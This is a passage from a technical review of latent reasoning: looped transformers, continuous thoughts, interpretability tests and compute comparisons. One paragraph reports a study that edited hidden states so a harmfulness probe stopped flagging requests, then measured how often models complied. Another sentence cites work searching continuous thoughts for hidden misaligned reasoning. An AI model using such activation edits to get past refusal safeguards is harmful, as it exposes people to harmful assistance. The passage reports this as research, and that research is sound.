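| 2 loops | 0.8 | 80.8 | 43.7 | 57.3 |
| 4 loops | 0.8 | 95.8 | 99.4 | 72.9 |
| 6 loops | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 86.2 |
| 8 loops | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.7 | 90.7 |
| 8 written steps | 0.8 | 81.0 | 47.3 | 76.5 |
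| 16 written steps | 0.8 | 81.4 | 47.6 | 80.9 |
| 32 written steps | 100.0 | 88.2 | 48.2 | 87.5 |
| 64 written steps | 100.0 | 100.0 | 82.5 | 94.8 |

The model combined 64 operations with six loops, as the theory predicts, but not with four. Written reasoning eventually did slightly better on connectivity and edit distance, but it used eight times as many steps.

Comparing looped models with written reasoning by number of steps favours the loops, because each loop recomputes every position while a written step computes only one. Xu and Sato argue that a loop and a written step take about the same time, since writing one token leaves most of the hardware idle. Their argument is less convincing for a busy server, which can use the idle capacity for other users' requests.

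*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* proves that a looped model can also imitate *m* written steps by running *m* loops over an input with *m* dummy tokens, updating one new position per loop. This saves no sequential steps. With polynomial padding and only (log *n*)ᵈ loops, a model stays within NC, so problems whose steps must be done one after another would still need more loops than that.

### One vector for a whole search

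The construction in *Reasoning by Superposition* shows how a continuous thought could search a graph in parallel. For example, a graph might have six nodes, A to F, with one-way links A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and F→D. The model starts at A and must identify which of E and F it can reach.

Suppose each node's embedding has a 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else. A vector can then hold a set of nodes by having equal positive numbers in their places. The prompt lists every link as a source, a target and a marker. A transformer with two layers computes each new thought as follows:

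1. The first layer copies each link's source and target into the vector at that link's marker.
2. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every marker whose source is already in the thought, and adds those links' targets.
3. The feed-forward part removes very small entries and makes the others equal. Normalisation then scales the vector to length 1.

| Thought | Links it follows | A | B | C | D | E | F |
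|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | A→B, A→C | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | All except F→D | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

After *c* thoughts, the vector is the sum of the embeddings of all nodes within *c* links of the start, divided by the square root of the number of those nodes. At the answer token, the model then compares the entries for E and F and picks E, because 0.45 is larger than 0.

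A model that writes one node at a time could also finish in two steps, by writing C and then E. If it starts with B, it reaches the dead end at D, has to go back, and writes four nodes in total. In general, the construction needs about as many thoughts as the graph's diameter *D*, the length of the longest of the shortest routes between nodes. The paper compares this with the best known result for written reasoning, which takes on the order of *n*² steps for *n* nodes.

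That comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The *n*² figure is an upper bound, and the paper leaves open whether written reasoning could take fewer steps. With equally wide vectors, a model that writes its steps could probably use attention to collect all the nodes it has written so far, find a link to a new node, and write that node. This would take at most about *n* steps, which can still be far more than *D*.

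The construction also needs vectors at least as wide as the vocabulary, so that no two embeddings overlap. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens requires at least 150,000 numbers per vector, while vectors in Llama-3.2-1B have 2,048. The construction fixes a maximum input length in advance, too. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) studies how training might produce such vectors, but researchers disagree about whether trained models rely on them.

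Continuous thoughts aren't the fastest method for every graph. If 1,024 nodes form a single line, a search from one end to the other takes 1,023 thoughts. A looped model with padding needs only about ten rounds, because each round can double the length of the routes it has found.

### What written tokens do better

Written reasoning needs less workspace inside the model than latent reasoning does. In Xu and Sato's proofs, a written chain evaluates the computation one node at a time, so the model needs to be only large enough for a single operation. Their latent version handles an entire level at once, and its size grows with the size of the whole computation. For the 2,048 operations in the larger lamp problem, the latent model would be roughly 2,048 times as big. Padding can supply the workspace instead, but it requires many more positions. A written "22" also stays in the context as an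 exact symbol that any later step can look up.

Written reasoning also gets randomness from sampling words. Some counting problems, such as counting the ways to make a certain type of logical formula true, are too hard to solve exactly, but an algorithm can estimate the answer by trying random cases. A model can run this algorithm in its chain of thought, but loops and continuous thoughts normally give the same result every time. Xu and Sato prove that written reasoning can therefore approximate some quantities that latent reasoning can't, even with polynomially many steps. In their experiments on colouring graphs, written reasoning also spread its answers more evenly over the valid colourings.

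This proof assumes that some counting problems have efficient random methods but no efficient deterministic ones. Many complexity theorists expect this assumption to be false, because they think pseudorandom numbers can replace truly random ones. Latent models can also use random numbers directly. Huginn starts its loops from random noise, and the soft-token methods add noise at each step. The result therefore shows an advantage of randomness, which written reasoning gets automatically, rather than a limit on what vectors can do.

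### Exploration against precise execution

Zou and colleagues argue that keeping options open conflicts with calculating precisely. They measure a model's commitment by the probability *I* of its most likely token, which they call the Symbolic Index. A high index protects against small errors, because the gap between the top two scores is at least

log(*I* / (1 − *I*)).

If the toy model gives "22" a probability of 0.99, the gap is at least 4.6, so a small disturbance won't change the token. At a probability of 0.6, the gap can be as small as 0.4.

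But commitment also moves the model away from an even choice between its options. If there are *B* valid options, the distance from an even choice is at least

log *B* + *I* log *I* + (1 − *I*) log((1 − *I*) / (*B* − 1)).

With three options, this is 0.15 when *I* is 0.6 and 1.04 when *I* is 0.99. (The formula is correct for the divergence of the model's probabilities from the even ones. Zou and colleagues state it for the reverse divergence, where it can fail slightly, but that also grows as the model becomes more certain.)

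They tested the idea by adding noise to GPT-2's internal states on GSM8K. Written reasoning kept its accuracy until the noise passed a threshold, then got much worse. Coconut lost accuracy with even slight noise. This supports the claim that choosing a token corrects small errors.

The evidence on exploration is weaker. Coconut was less sensitive to noise on ProsQA, which Zou and colleagues attribute to exploratory tasks tolerating small deviations. But when Aswal and colleagues removed Coconut's thoughts on ProsQA, accuracy barely changed, so noise in those thoughts would do little harm anyway. Coconut's index was also low on both tasks, which might mean that its hidden states represented several words, or just that they don't correspond to words.

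The trade-off also applies to one step at a time. A model that commits to every token can still explore by writing out one option, rejecting it and trying another, or by answering the same question several times. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that sampling several chains adds exploration, but their proof covers only a single chain.

### From possible weights to trained models

A proof that a transformer can solve a problem may rely on weights that no training run would find. Xu and Sato prove that loops and continuous thoughts have the same power for (log *n*)ᵏ steps, but they used only loops in their experiments because Coconut was harder to train. Even with loops, some tasks needed a curriculum. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) notes that looped models with padding often fail on problems unlike their training data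 unless they get structured guidance. Its method trains each latent position to predict a token from a written solution.

The proofs also let resources grow with the input, but trained models often stop benefiting from extra resources much earlier. Ouro gets worse beyond the four loops it was trained with, and GPT-6 Astra gained nothing on competition maths from counting past 500. The theory predicts results better when researchers train a model for the exact task in the proof. Merrill and Sabharwal did this for state tracking, and the depth their models needed grew roughly with log *n*, as they had predicted.

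## What do continuous thought vectors encode?

In small models trained on arithmetic, continuous thoughts often hold intermediate results that researchers can decode, and replacing one sometimes changes the answer to match. On Coconut's graph-search task, the thoughts seem to hold several branches of the search, but the model scores almost the same without the thoughts. The clearest evidence that models depend on thoughts holding several candidates comes from small models trained from scratch. Looped models are harder to interpret because the same state can look meaningful or like gibberish depending on the decoding method.

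### Four tools and one word problem

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) decoded the thoughts of small Coconut and CODI models. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes per crossword and 5 minutes per sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The written solution for her total time is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70.

The simplest tool is the logit lens, which decodes a hidden state with the output matrix. The table shows the result for a Coconut model based on GPT-2, on a question it answered correctly. The first six states go back into the model as thoughts, and the seventh is the state the model computes at the last thought.

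| State | Top token | Some others in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer marker | 3, 10, 30 |
| 2 | 30 | −20, 20, 300 |
| 3 | End-of-text marker | "whereas", "plus" |
| 4 | Answer marker | 5, 8, 20 |
| 5 | 40 | 7.0, 44, 4 |
| 6 | Answer marker | 30, 332 |
| 7 | 70 | 74, 370 |

The model seems to gather the numbers for each product and then multiply them. But the lens shows only which tokens a state points towards. The model might never use the 30, and a state might also hold a number in a form that the output matrix can't decode.

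A probe can find numbers that the lens misses. Researchers would run the model on thousands of problems like Carmen's with different numbers, then train a simple function to predict the first product from the second state. If the function also works on new problems, the state contains information about the product. However, a probe may work out the product from other numbers in the state, or pick up information that the model ignores. (*Ulterior Motives*, a 2026 paper, looks for misaligned reasoning in continuous thoughts.)

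To find out whether a model uses a continuous thought, researchers have to change that thought. They can remove it, add noise to it or push it in a chosen direction. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the thought, though it may have reached the answer another way once the thought was gone. If accuracy falls, the model may have lost useful information, or the unfamiliar input may simply have disrupted its computation.

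Swapping thoughts between problems gives clearer evidence because researchers can predict a specific answer. Suppose that in a second version of the problem, Carmen solves 9 sudokus in 45 minutes. Researchers put the fifth state from that run into the original run, where she solves 8. If the model answers 75, it used the second product from the swapped state. If it answers 70, it got the 40 from somewhere else, such as the question. Any other answer shows only that the swap disrupted the model.

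### Does Coconut keep several branches open?

Hao and colleagues studied Coconut's thoughts on ProsQA by making the model switch back to words after one or two thoughts and calculating the probability of each category it could name next. In their example, Alex belongs to four categories. After one thought, the most likely category was "lempus" at 0.33. After two, it was "rorpus" at 0.87, even though "rorpus" lies on a different branch from "lempus". Across the test set, probability was spread more widely after the first thought than after the second. Hao and colleagues interpret this as breadth-first search, which explores all branches one level at a time.

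Mere uncertainty about which branch to take could produce the same probabilities. Aswal and colleagues also found the pattern in a control model trained on Coconut's curriculum with learned pause tokens instead of continuous thoughts. This model therefore had no feedback from its last layer to its first. When they kept the feedback but mixed other training stages into the curriculum 30 percent of the time, the pattern reversed. The pattern therefore seems to depend more on the curriculum than on the continuous thoughts.

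Other groups also found that Coconut's accuracy on ProsQA barely depends on its thoughts. *The Illusion of Superposition?* removed them from four fine-tuned models with 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and accuracy fell by at most one point. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained each model to answer directly, with written steps, or with continuous thoughts, so that all three modes had the same training. Their Coconut models scored the same on ProsQA with thoughts as without.

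The decoded thoughts suggest why. *The Illusion of Superposition?* found that the final answer dominated Coconut's thoughts from the first step, whereas in a model that wrote its steps, the next category on the path dominated until the last step. Coconut had probably found the answer while reading the question and then carried it through its thoughts. Aswal and colleagues found that these thoughts hardly changed from one step to the next on this task, which is hard to reconcile with a search that advances one level per thought.

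Continuous thoughts can still affect the answer. Aswal and colleagues found the directions in these vectors that the model's loss was most sensitive to. Deleting those directions did not reduce accuracy on ProsQA, but strongly amplifying them changed many more answers than amplifying random directions did.

Small models trained from scratch behave differently. On a simplified ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 symbols, their decoded thoughts favoured the correct next node but left substantial probability on its wrong neighbours. Removing the thoughts cut a two-layer model's accuracy from 94.5 to 13.8 percent. This probably overstates their effect, because the model was trained to name the first node after one thought, the second after two, and so on, so it is unlikely to name the final node after none.

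These models also needed wide vectors to make much use of continuous thoughts. Among models with about 15 million parameters, one with two layers and 768 numbers per vector scored 96.0 percent with thoughts and 30.9 percent without. One with 12 layers and 320 numbers per vector hardly used its thoughts, scoring 72.4 percent with them and 70.0 percent without.

Ordinary pretraining may explain why fine-tuned models don't keep several candidates. *The Illusion of Superposition?* fed equal mixtures of random tokens to Pythia-1B, an open model with copies saved throughout training. The last layer's predictions were widely spread in early copies and increasingly concentrated on a few tokens in later ones. This fits Wu and colleagues' suggestion that next-token training makes soft tokens collapse to their most likely word.

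The findings on models trained from scratch are therefore consistent with those on fine-tuned models, and both are consistent with the proof that a transformer could search this way. The disagreement is about what Hao and colleagues' fine-tuned model does, and I think the control experiments are strong evidence against their explanation.

### Intermediate results in arithmetic

The evidence for structured reasoning is stronger in arithmetic. Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the top ten tokens of each state for a complete correct solution in which the numbers in each calculation appeared before its result. When the search could also use numbers from the question, it found a solution for 93 percent of the correct answers from Coconut with GPT-2, and for 65 to 71 percent of those from Coconut with Llama 3.2 1B and both CODI models. It found solutions taken from other problems only 2 to 8 percent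 of the time, even counting the best of five.

For 24 to 36 percent of wrong answers, the search also found a correct solution encoded in the states, but they usually encoded an incorrect solution more strongly.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe then changed numbers in the question and checked whether the decoded results changed as expected. For Coconut with GPT-2, they confirmed every step of a solution in 67 percent of correct answers when all three checks had to succeed, and in 93 percent when one was enough. The states therefore change with the numbers in the question, but this test doesn't show whether the answer depends on the states.

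It is unclear how far this extends to longer problems. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studied CODI on polynomial calculations that must be done in sequence. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, the paper found encoded intermediate states in tasks with fewer than three steps.

Readable numbers also appear in models without continuous thoughts. The pause-token control from Aswal and colleagues produced correct intermediate results more often than CODI but scored much lower on GSM8K. A decoded number is therefore poor evidence that a model uses a particular mechanism.

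Replacing vectors provides better evidence of what they encode. In December 2025, researchers tested a CODI model based on Llama 3.2 1B on 1,000 three-step problems built from 20 templates. The first intermediate result appeared in the third vector and the second in the fifth. Replacing either vector with an average from other problems preserved accuracy if those problems had the same intermediate result, but reduced it if they had a different one. When the researchers replaced the fifth vector, the model usually didn't give the answer that the new value implied, perhaps because the question still contained the original numbers, but it did so much more often than after a random replacement.

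The researchers removed that source of information by averaging the model's internal states for the question over 50 versions with different numbers. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original thoughts raised accuracy to about 20 percent, compared with 55 percent normally. Thoughts from other problems with the same intermediate results worked equally well, so the model was probably using those results.

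Aswal and colleagues found something similar when they gave models a question with a different answer and restored states from the original run at selected positions. They measured recovery as

1 − *K*ₚ / *K*𝒸,

where *K*𝒸 is how far the wrong question moves the model's predictions from the original ones, and *K*ₚ is how far they remain after the repair. A value of 1 means full recovery. On GSM8K, restoring all the thoughts together gave the best recovery for both Coconut and CODI, so the thoughts can outweigh the numbers in the question. On ProsQA, restoring the thoughts gave no recovery at all.

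A model may use its thoughts without needing them. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's models with several modes, Coconut scored within a point on GSM8K whether it used thoughts or answered directly. CODI gained 5.9 points from thoughts with GPT-2 but lost 2.4 with Llama. The December 2025 study, however, found a gain of 4.9 points with Llama.

The Coconut result seems to conflict with Hao and colleagues' finding that thoughts raise scores by more than 12 points under the same curriculum, but training several modes together may have weakened the thoughts. With GPT-2, written reasoning outscored Coconut by 19 points in the shared model, but by 8.5 when Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained the two separately. Their shared-model comparison therefore doesn't establish how much the thoughts help when a model trains only on them.

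### Opposite conclusions from similar results

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, conclude that continuous thoughts are faithful, compressed versions of reasoning steps. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* calls them placeholders. Yet in both papers' experiments, altering the thoughts usually did not change the answer.

| Source | Change | Answers that changed |
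|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Remove all thoughts | 10.7% |
| Chang and colleagues | Swap in thoughts from another problem | 2.5% |
| Chang and colleagues | Swap in written reasoning from another problem | 95.0% |
| Chang and colleagues | Push an early thought towards the correct answer | 21.5–24.1% |
| *Do Latent Tokens Think?* | Swap in thoughts from another problem | 7.8–23.1% |
| *Do Latent Tokens Think?* | Swap in written reasoning from another problem | 52.8–74.9% |

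Chang and colleagues say that the swap transfers a reasoning plan, but it changed only 2.5 percent of answers, which is weak support. Pushing a thought towards the correct answer had more effect, but the researchers used that answer to choose the direction. The test therefore shows that thoughts can steer the model, but it doesn't show that they already contained the reasoning.

Their evidence about content is better but also limited. They trained a linear map from the thoughts to the hidden states at the end of matching written steps. Mapped thoughts had a cosine similarity to those states, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way, 0.61 higher than unmapped thoughts did. Unmapped thoughts are a weak baseline, because hidden states often have a lot in common and the map may partly have learned their average. With the logit lens, the top token matched the written step 38 percent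 of the time.

*Do Latent Tokens Think?* tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Swapping continuous thoughts barely changed their accuracy on MMLU. Llama 3 8B's accuracy went from 60.9 to 61.0 percent, while swapping written reasoning lowered it from 62.8 to 43.4 percent. But the models had learned to use continuous thoughts on ProntoQA, where Coconut rarely needs them, and MMLU has a different kind of question. Written reasoning also often states the answer, so swapping it is more disruptive.

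In another test, the researchers changed hidden states so that a probe would no longer classify a request as harmful, then checked whether the model complied. Llama 3 8B complied with 50.0 percent of requests when they changed the hidden states of written tokens, and 5.0 percent when they changed those of continuous thoughts. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 11.9 and 9.6 percent, so the difference depends a lot on the model.

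The paper also argues that Coconut encourages shortcuts. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions where C was correct 75 percent of the time. On a balanced test, C made up about 70 percent of the model's wrong answers, compared with about 30 percent after training on ordinary data. For HotpotQA, which requires combining facts, they added passages to the training data that hinted at the correct answer. Accuracy was close to 100 percent when the test passages hinted at the correct answer, 13 percent without hints, and almost zero when they hinted at a wrong answer.

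These are large effects, but the researchers didn't use the same biased data to train a comparison model that writes its steps. Reliance on hints jumped after the first epoch, when continuous thoughts began to replace written steps, but the model had also seen more biased examples by then. The experiment shows that Coconut can learn shortcuts, but not that it learns them more readily than a model that writes its steps.

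### Reading the loops in Huginn

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for step-by-step reasoning in Huginn as it ran 16 loops. They used arithmetic problems with three single-digit numbers, such as 2 × 3 + 1, and told the model to give only the answer. If the model worked in steps, the intermediate result, 6, should become prominent before the answer, 7.

The results depended on the decoding method. With the plain logit lens, the state after the fourth core layer gave words such as "unity" and "friendships". When the researchers ran the same state through the coda, Huginn's final layers, before decoding it, they got digits. After the first core layer, the plain lens instead gave mostly digits, and the coda gave general words such as "answer".

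Using the better method for each layer, Lu and colleagues followed 67 problems that Huginn answered correctly. Both numbers became prominent in the first few loops, with the final answer generally ahead. In most cases the order reversed around the sixth loop, which the researchers don't explain. They also found that extra loops barely helped on GSM8K when the model couldn't write its steps. Accuracy rose from 3.1 percent with 4 loops to 4.9 percent with 32, then stopped improving. With written reasoning, it was 24.9 percent.

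This is weak evidence against step-by-step reasoning in loops generally. The sums may be short enough for Huginn to do both operations within one loop, and Lu and colleagues didn't try swapping states. In Ouro, later loops redirect the search for a second fact, but Ouro was built and trained differently, so the two results don't conflict.

### Do the loops settle?

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo et al., 2026) tracked the states of four models on 256 GSM8K problems, comparing each state with the one after 128 loops. The states of Huginn, Parcae and a converted Llama settled quickly, while Ouro's kept drifting.

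In the models that settled, each layer approached its own fixed point, a state that further loops don't change. The hidden state therefore went through the same sequence of values on every loop, which probably explains why Lu and colleagues found regular differences between Huginn's layers. The attention patterns also became nearly constant, so later loops mostly repeated the same computation.

Settling depends partly on whether the model receives the question again on every loop. For some looped models, Blayney and colleagues write the update as

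*x*ₜ₊₁ = *Ax*ₜ + *Be* + *R*,

where *x* is the state, *e* is the embedded question and *R* covers the nonlinear part. Ignoring *R*, the state settles only if *A* shrinks it over repeated loops. In the toy version of Huginn, where each loop halves the state, *A* is 0.5. In the converted Llama, the corresponding long-run factor is 0.48. Ouro doesn't receive the question again, but that can't fully explain its drift. In tests on untrained models, its arrangement of normalisation layers was unstable even when the question was added on every loop.

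Tokens in the same text can settle at different times. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) counts a token in Huginn as settled when its state changes by less than 2 percent in one loop. Later tokens sometimes settled before earlier ones, and the correlation between position and settling time was only 0.14. A few tokens may never settle. Geiping and colleagues saw some states move in orbits, though Blayney and colleagues found this rare.

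Some of this movement helps with the computation. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* studied two small puzzle solvers, FPRM, whose state flips from side to side near a solution, and HRM, whose state spirals towards it. If each update multiplies the size of this oscillation by *r*, shrinking it to a fraction δ takes about

log(1/δ) / (−log *r*)

updates. Reaching 1 percent takes about 44 updates when *r* is 0.9 and 7 when it is 0.5. Removing the oscillation near the solution made the rest of the state settle sooner without changing the answer. But suppressing it in FPRM before the answer had stabilised lowered accuracy.

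## Does latent reasoning match written reasoning at the same cost?

The answer depends on whether cost means time, computation or number of weights. On grade-school maths, one latent method scores within one or two points of written reasoning in a 3-billion-parameter model and takes less than half the time to reason, but it does far more computation. Looped models beat ordinary models with the same number of weights, but at equal computation they are about even on reasoning and worse on knowledge. Few studies compare latent methods with strong models that reason at length.

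### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The number of parameters determines how much memory a model's weights take up. The number of operations at inference determines how many users a busy server can handle, while a single user notices only the waiting time. Training also requires data and computation. Two methods matched on one of these measures usually differ on the others, so which method does better can depend on which measure is matched.

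*Closing the Loop* (Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues, 2026) compares a looped model with 1.4 billion parameters to two ordinary models trained on the same 310 billion tokens. One ordinary model also has 1.4 billion parameters, so its weights take up the same memory. The other has 3.9 billion, so one pass through it takes as much inference computation as three loops of the looped model. On GSM8K, the looped model scored 81.6 percent with three loops, well above the smaller ordinary model's 69.1 percent and close to the larger one's 82.8 percent.

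Training the looped model with four loops took about four times as much computation as training the small ordinary model and 1.4 times as much as training the large one. With the same amount of computation as the looped model, the ordinary models could have learned from proportionally more text, but the researchers didn't test this.

A fair comparison also has to use the same rule for ending answers. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) added a loop to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that often repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. The looped model averaged 48.2 percent on GSM8K and MATH-500, compared with 43.9 for an identically trained model without the loop. They then tried budget forcing, in which software ends the reasoning shortly before the token limit so that the model always answers. This raised the unlooped model's average to 54.2 percent without extra compute.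 The looped model reached 56.5 under the same rule, so the loop still helped, but by about half as much.

### What 25 tokens or six thoughts cost

This comparison assumes a 12-layer model the size of GPT-2 Small and counts only the work between the question and the answer. A layer pass is one position run through one layer, and a cache entry is one key and one value for one position in one layer.

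| Method | Layer passes | Layers run in sequence | KV cache entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 written tokens | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 6 continuous thoughts | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| 25 written tokens, four loops | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 78 latent positions, six loops in parallel | 5,616 | 72 | 936 |

The first row is 25 × 12, the second is 6 × 12, and the third is 25 × 12 × 4. In these three rows, each pass must wait for the one before it. The looped model needs only 300 cache entries if it keeps just the last loop's keys and values, as Ouro can. The looped model would have to solve the problem in six tokens instead of 25 to use no more layer passes than the ordinary model.

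The last row uses the dimensions of LOTUS, a method from Fan and colleagues, when they applied it to GPT-2. It does 19 times as much work as written reasoning, but needs only about a quarter as many steps in sequence because it processes all 78 positions together. (It also makes a further pass to prepare the answer, which the table leaves out.)

Continuous thoughts use the fewest resources on every measure, but Coconut scored about nine points below written reasoning on GSM8K with GPT-2. Counting the question's tokens also reduces the saving in computation from 76 percent to 15 percent. A 100-token question adds 1,200 layer passes to either method, which brings the totals to 1,272 with thoughts and 1,500 with written tokens. The waiting time still falls a lot, because the model reads all the question's tokens in parallel.

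Counting generated tokens can mislead for a similar reason. In the method of Amos and colleagues, a small added block generates the thoughts and runs much faster than the full model, so they measured elapsed time instead of tokens.

### How LOTUS narrows the gap

LOTUS combines padding with loops. For the Llama models, it puts six blocks of 25 latent positions between the question and the answer, then runs the whole model over all 150 positions six times. Each loop receives the previous loop's output added to the original latent embeddings.

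In training, the first block has to predict the tokens of the first written step, the second block those of the second step, and so on. The model makes these predictions with its usual output matrix after the last loop, and a separate loss trains it to write the answer. Training starts from a model that can already write solutions and replaces one written step with a latent block per epoch, as Coconut's curriculum does. At test time, the model never turns the latent positions into text.

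The table shows accuracy on GSM8K in percent. All the models trained on solutions written as equations.

| Method | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 19.1 | 28.8 | 38.3 |
| Coconut | 36.6 | 33.2 | – |
| CODI | 42.0 | 52.7 | 60.8 |
| CODI with SIM-CoT | 42.6 | 56.1 | 62.3 |
| PCCoT | 49.5 | 54.2 | 54.7 |
| KaVa | – | 56.5 | 65.7 |
| LOTUS | 44.1 | 57.3 | 70.0 |
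| LOTUS with CODI's loss | 43.1 | 58.3 | 70.6 |
| Written reasoning | 42.7 | 58.4 | 71.5 |

SIM-CoT trains an extra decoder to reconstruct each written step from the matching latent thought. PCCoT and KaVa refine 24 latent tokens in parallel over three passes. PCCoT beat written reasoning by 7 points with GPT-2 but trailed it by 17 points with the 3B model, so results from the smallest models don't reliably predict results from larger ones. Small differences between rows are unreliable because Fan and colleagues took the scores for Coconut, PCCoT and KaVa from earlier papers.

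On GSM8K, LOTUS trails written reasoning by 1.5 points with a 3-billion-parameter model. The test has 1,319 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points from sampling, and the true gap could be close to zero. On three other sets of arithmetic problems, LOTUS averaged 63.9 percent and written reasoning 62.1 percent.

On one H100 chip answering one question at a time, the 3B model spent 133 milliseconds reasoning with LOTUS and 339 with written equations. When the training solutions were in full sentences, LOTUS took 141 milliseconds and written reasoning took 964, with accuracies of 68.1 and 68.4 percent respectively. But LOTUS processes 150 positions six times, or 900 in total, compared with about 25 for a typical solution written as equations. This extra computation matters little for a single user but a lot on a busy server.

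LOTUS would use less compute with fewer positions. With five per block instead of 25, accuracy fell only to 67.5 percent, though that still means 180 runs. Reducing the number of loops lowered accuracy more, to 52.6 percent for a model trained with four loops and 14.6 percent for one trained with two.

The latent positions are unusually easy to read. When Fan and colleagues decoded them with the output matrix, the top choice matched the reference solution's token 71 percent of the time. However, they tested the method only on maths, and the model has to write out any steps beyond the sixth. Their written baseline used short solutions, so they didn't compare the method with a model that reasons for thousands of tokens.

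### An outside test of four methods

In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained Coconut, CODI, SIM-CoT and CoLaR on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, then varied the number of latent steps at test time. On GSM8K, accuracy generally rose with more steps. CODI on Llama still scored around 30 percent with no latent steps, so part of its usual score comes from answering directly.

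Removing all the latent steps from Coconut, CODI or SIM-CoT barely changed accuracy on ProsQA, the graph-search task. Only CoLaR's accuracy fell, to about the level of guessing. This extends the earlier findings about Coconut to other methods. A fair baseline for latent reasoning on this task is therefore the same trained model answering directly, which scores about as well and uses less compute.

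*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) has the largest independent reproduction of Coconut and CODI covered in this report. It trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with both methods, and that model is still small by current standards.

### What pretraining with loops buys

Models that learn to loop during pretraining usually write their reasoning too, so these comparisons test whether loops make each written token more useful. The table gives more results from Marchenko and colleagues, in percent. The results in the last two columns use equal amounts of inference computation.

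| Task | Ordinary 1.4B | Looped 1.4B, three loops | Ordinary 3.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 69.1 | 81.6 | 82.8 |
| MATH | 54.1 | 63.6 | 64.5 |
| DROP (reading with calculation) | 38.6 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| CRUXEval-I (finding a program's input) | 4.6 | 19.5 | 21.8 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting its output) | 6.2 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| MMLU | 46.5 | 55.9 | 58.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 17.5 | 24.3 | 28.2 |
| HellaSwag | 57.3 | 58.9 | 67.9 |

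The looped model scores within about two points of the larger one on maths, reading and code, but trails by up to nine points on knowledge and common sense. This fits Ouro's experiment with imaginary biographies, which found that looping doesn't help a model store more facts. A fourth loop raised the looped model's scores to 83.3 percent on GSM8K and 60.6 on DROP, slightly above the larger model's, but took about a third more computation. The researchers trained each model only once, so differences of a point or two could be chance.

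In practice, the looped model's memory advantage can be small. Its weights take up 4.6 GiB less than the 3.9B model's, but its cache is just as large because it keeps separate entries for each loop. One H100 had room for 30 texts of 4,096 tokens at once with the looped model and 28 with the 3.9B model. The two models generated text at similar speeds.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, put a number on the trade-off by training 116 small models with one, two, four or eight loops. If *A* is the number of parameters the model uses once and *B* the number it reuses in *r* loops, it predicts text about as well as an ordinary model with

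*A* + *r*^0.46 × *B*

parameters, given the same training text. Four loops make the repeated layers worth 1.9 times their size, while their computation goes up fourfold. For example, a four-loop model with 410 million parameters performs like an ordinary one with 580 million, but costs as much to train as one with a billion. The exponent depends on the design. It rose to 0.65 when the researchers carried two parallel streams of state between loops.

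These figures are for predicting text. The models were too small to show a consistent difference on maths word problems. *CHASE* (2026) found the same pattern with another architecture, Mamba-2. Its looped models predicted text better than ordinary models with the same number of parameters, but worse than ordinary models that used the same amount of computation. They were still competitive on other benchmarks.

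One apparent exception comes from text diffusion. In *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a 14-layer model that repeated two of its layers eight times beat an ordinary 21-layer model by 2.7 points on GSM8K, with equal training computation. But at test time it runs 28 layers per revision, so it needs more computation than the 21-layer model.

### Adding a loop after training

Adding the loop during fine-tuning takes less computation. Sukthanker and Cameron did this with three Qwen3.5 models and required each loop to pass two tests. The looped model first had to beat the same model fine-tuned without the loop. It then had to beat the best result the unlooped model could get with the same inference computation, for example by writing longer answers.

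If a loop repeats *m* of a model's *N* layers once, each token takes (*N* + *m*)/*N* times as much computation. For the 0.8B model, the ratio is (24 + 6)/24, or 1.25. This was the only model that passed both tests. Its average on GSM8K and MATH-500 rose from 44.2 to 48.3 percent, and it led by about three points at equal computation. For the 4B and 9B models, the loop lowered the average by about half a point, which could be chance.

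The benchmarks were hard enough to show a gain. After longer fine-tuning, the 9B model beat the 4B model by more than 12 points on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, while adding a loop to the 4B model raised its scores by at most half a point. Where memory allows, a larger model is a much better choice than a looped smaller one. The unlooped 4B model takes only 1.4 times as long per token as the looped 0.8B model, but scored 83 percent, compared with 48 percent for the looped model.

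These loops were trained on less than half a billion tokens. Marchenko and colleagues used 60 billion to convert Qwen3-1.7B into a looped model, which scored 71.0 percent on GSM8K, compared with 66.6 percent for the same model given the same extra training without loops. Qwen3-4B, also trained without loops, scored 82.9 percent with somewhat more inference compute. According to Sukthanker and Cameron, *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (2026) also found that a fixed number of loops did worse at equal computation, but that letting the number vary by token helped.

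### Competition maths and code

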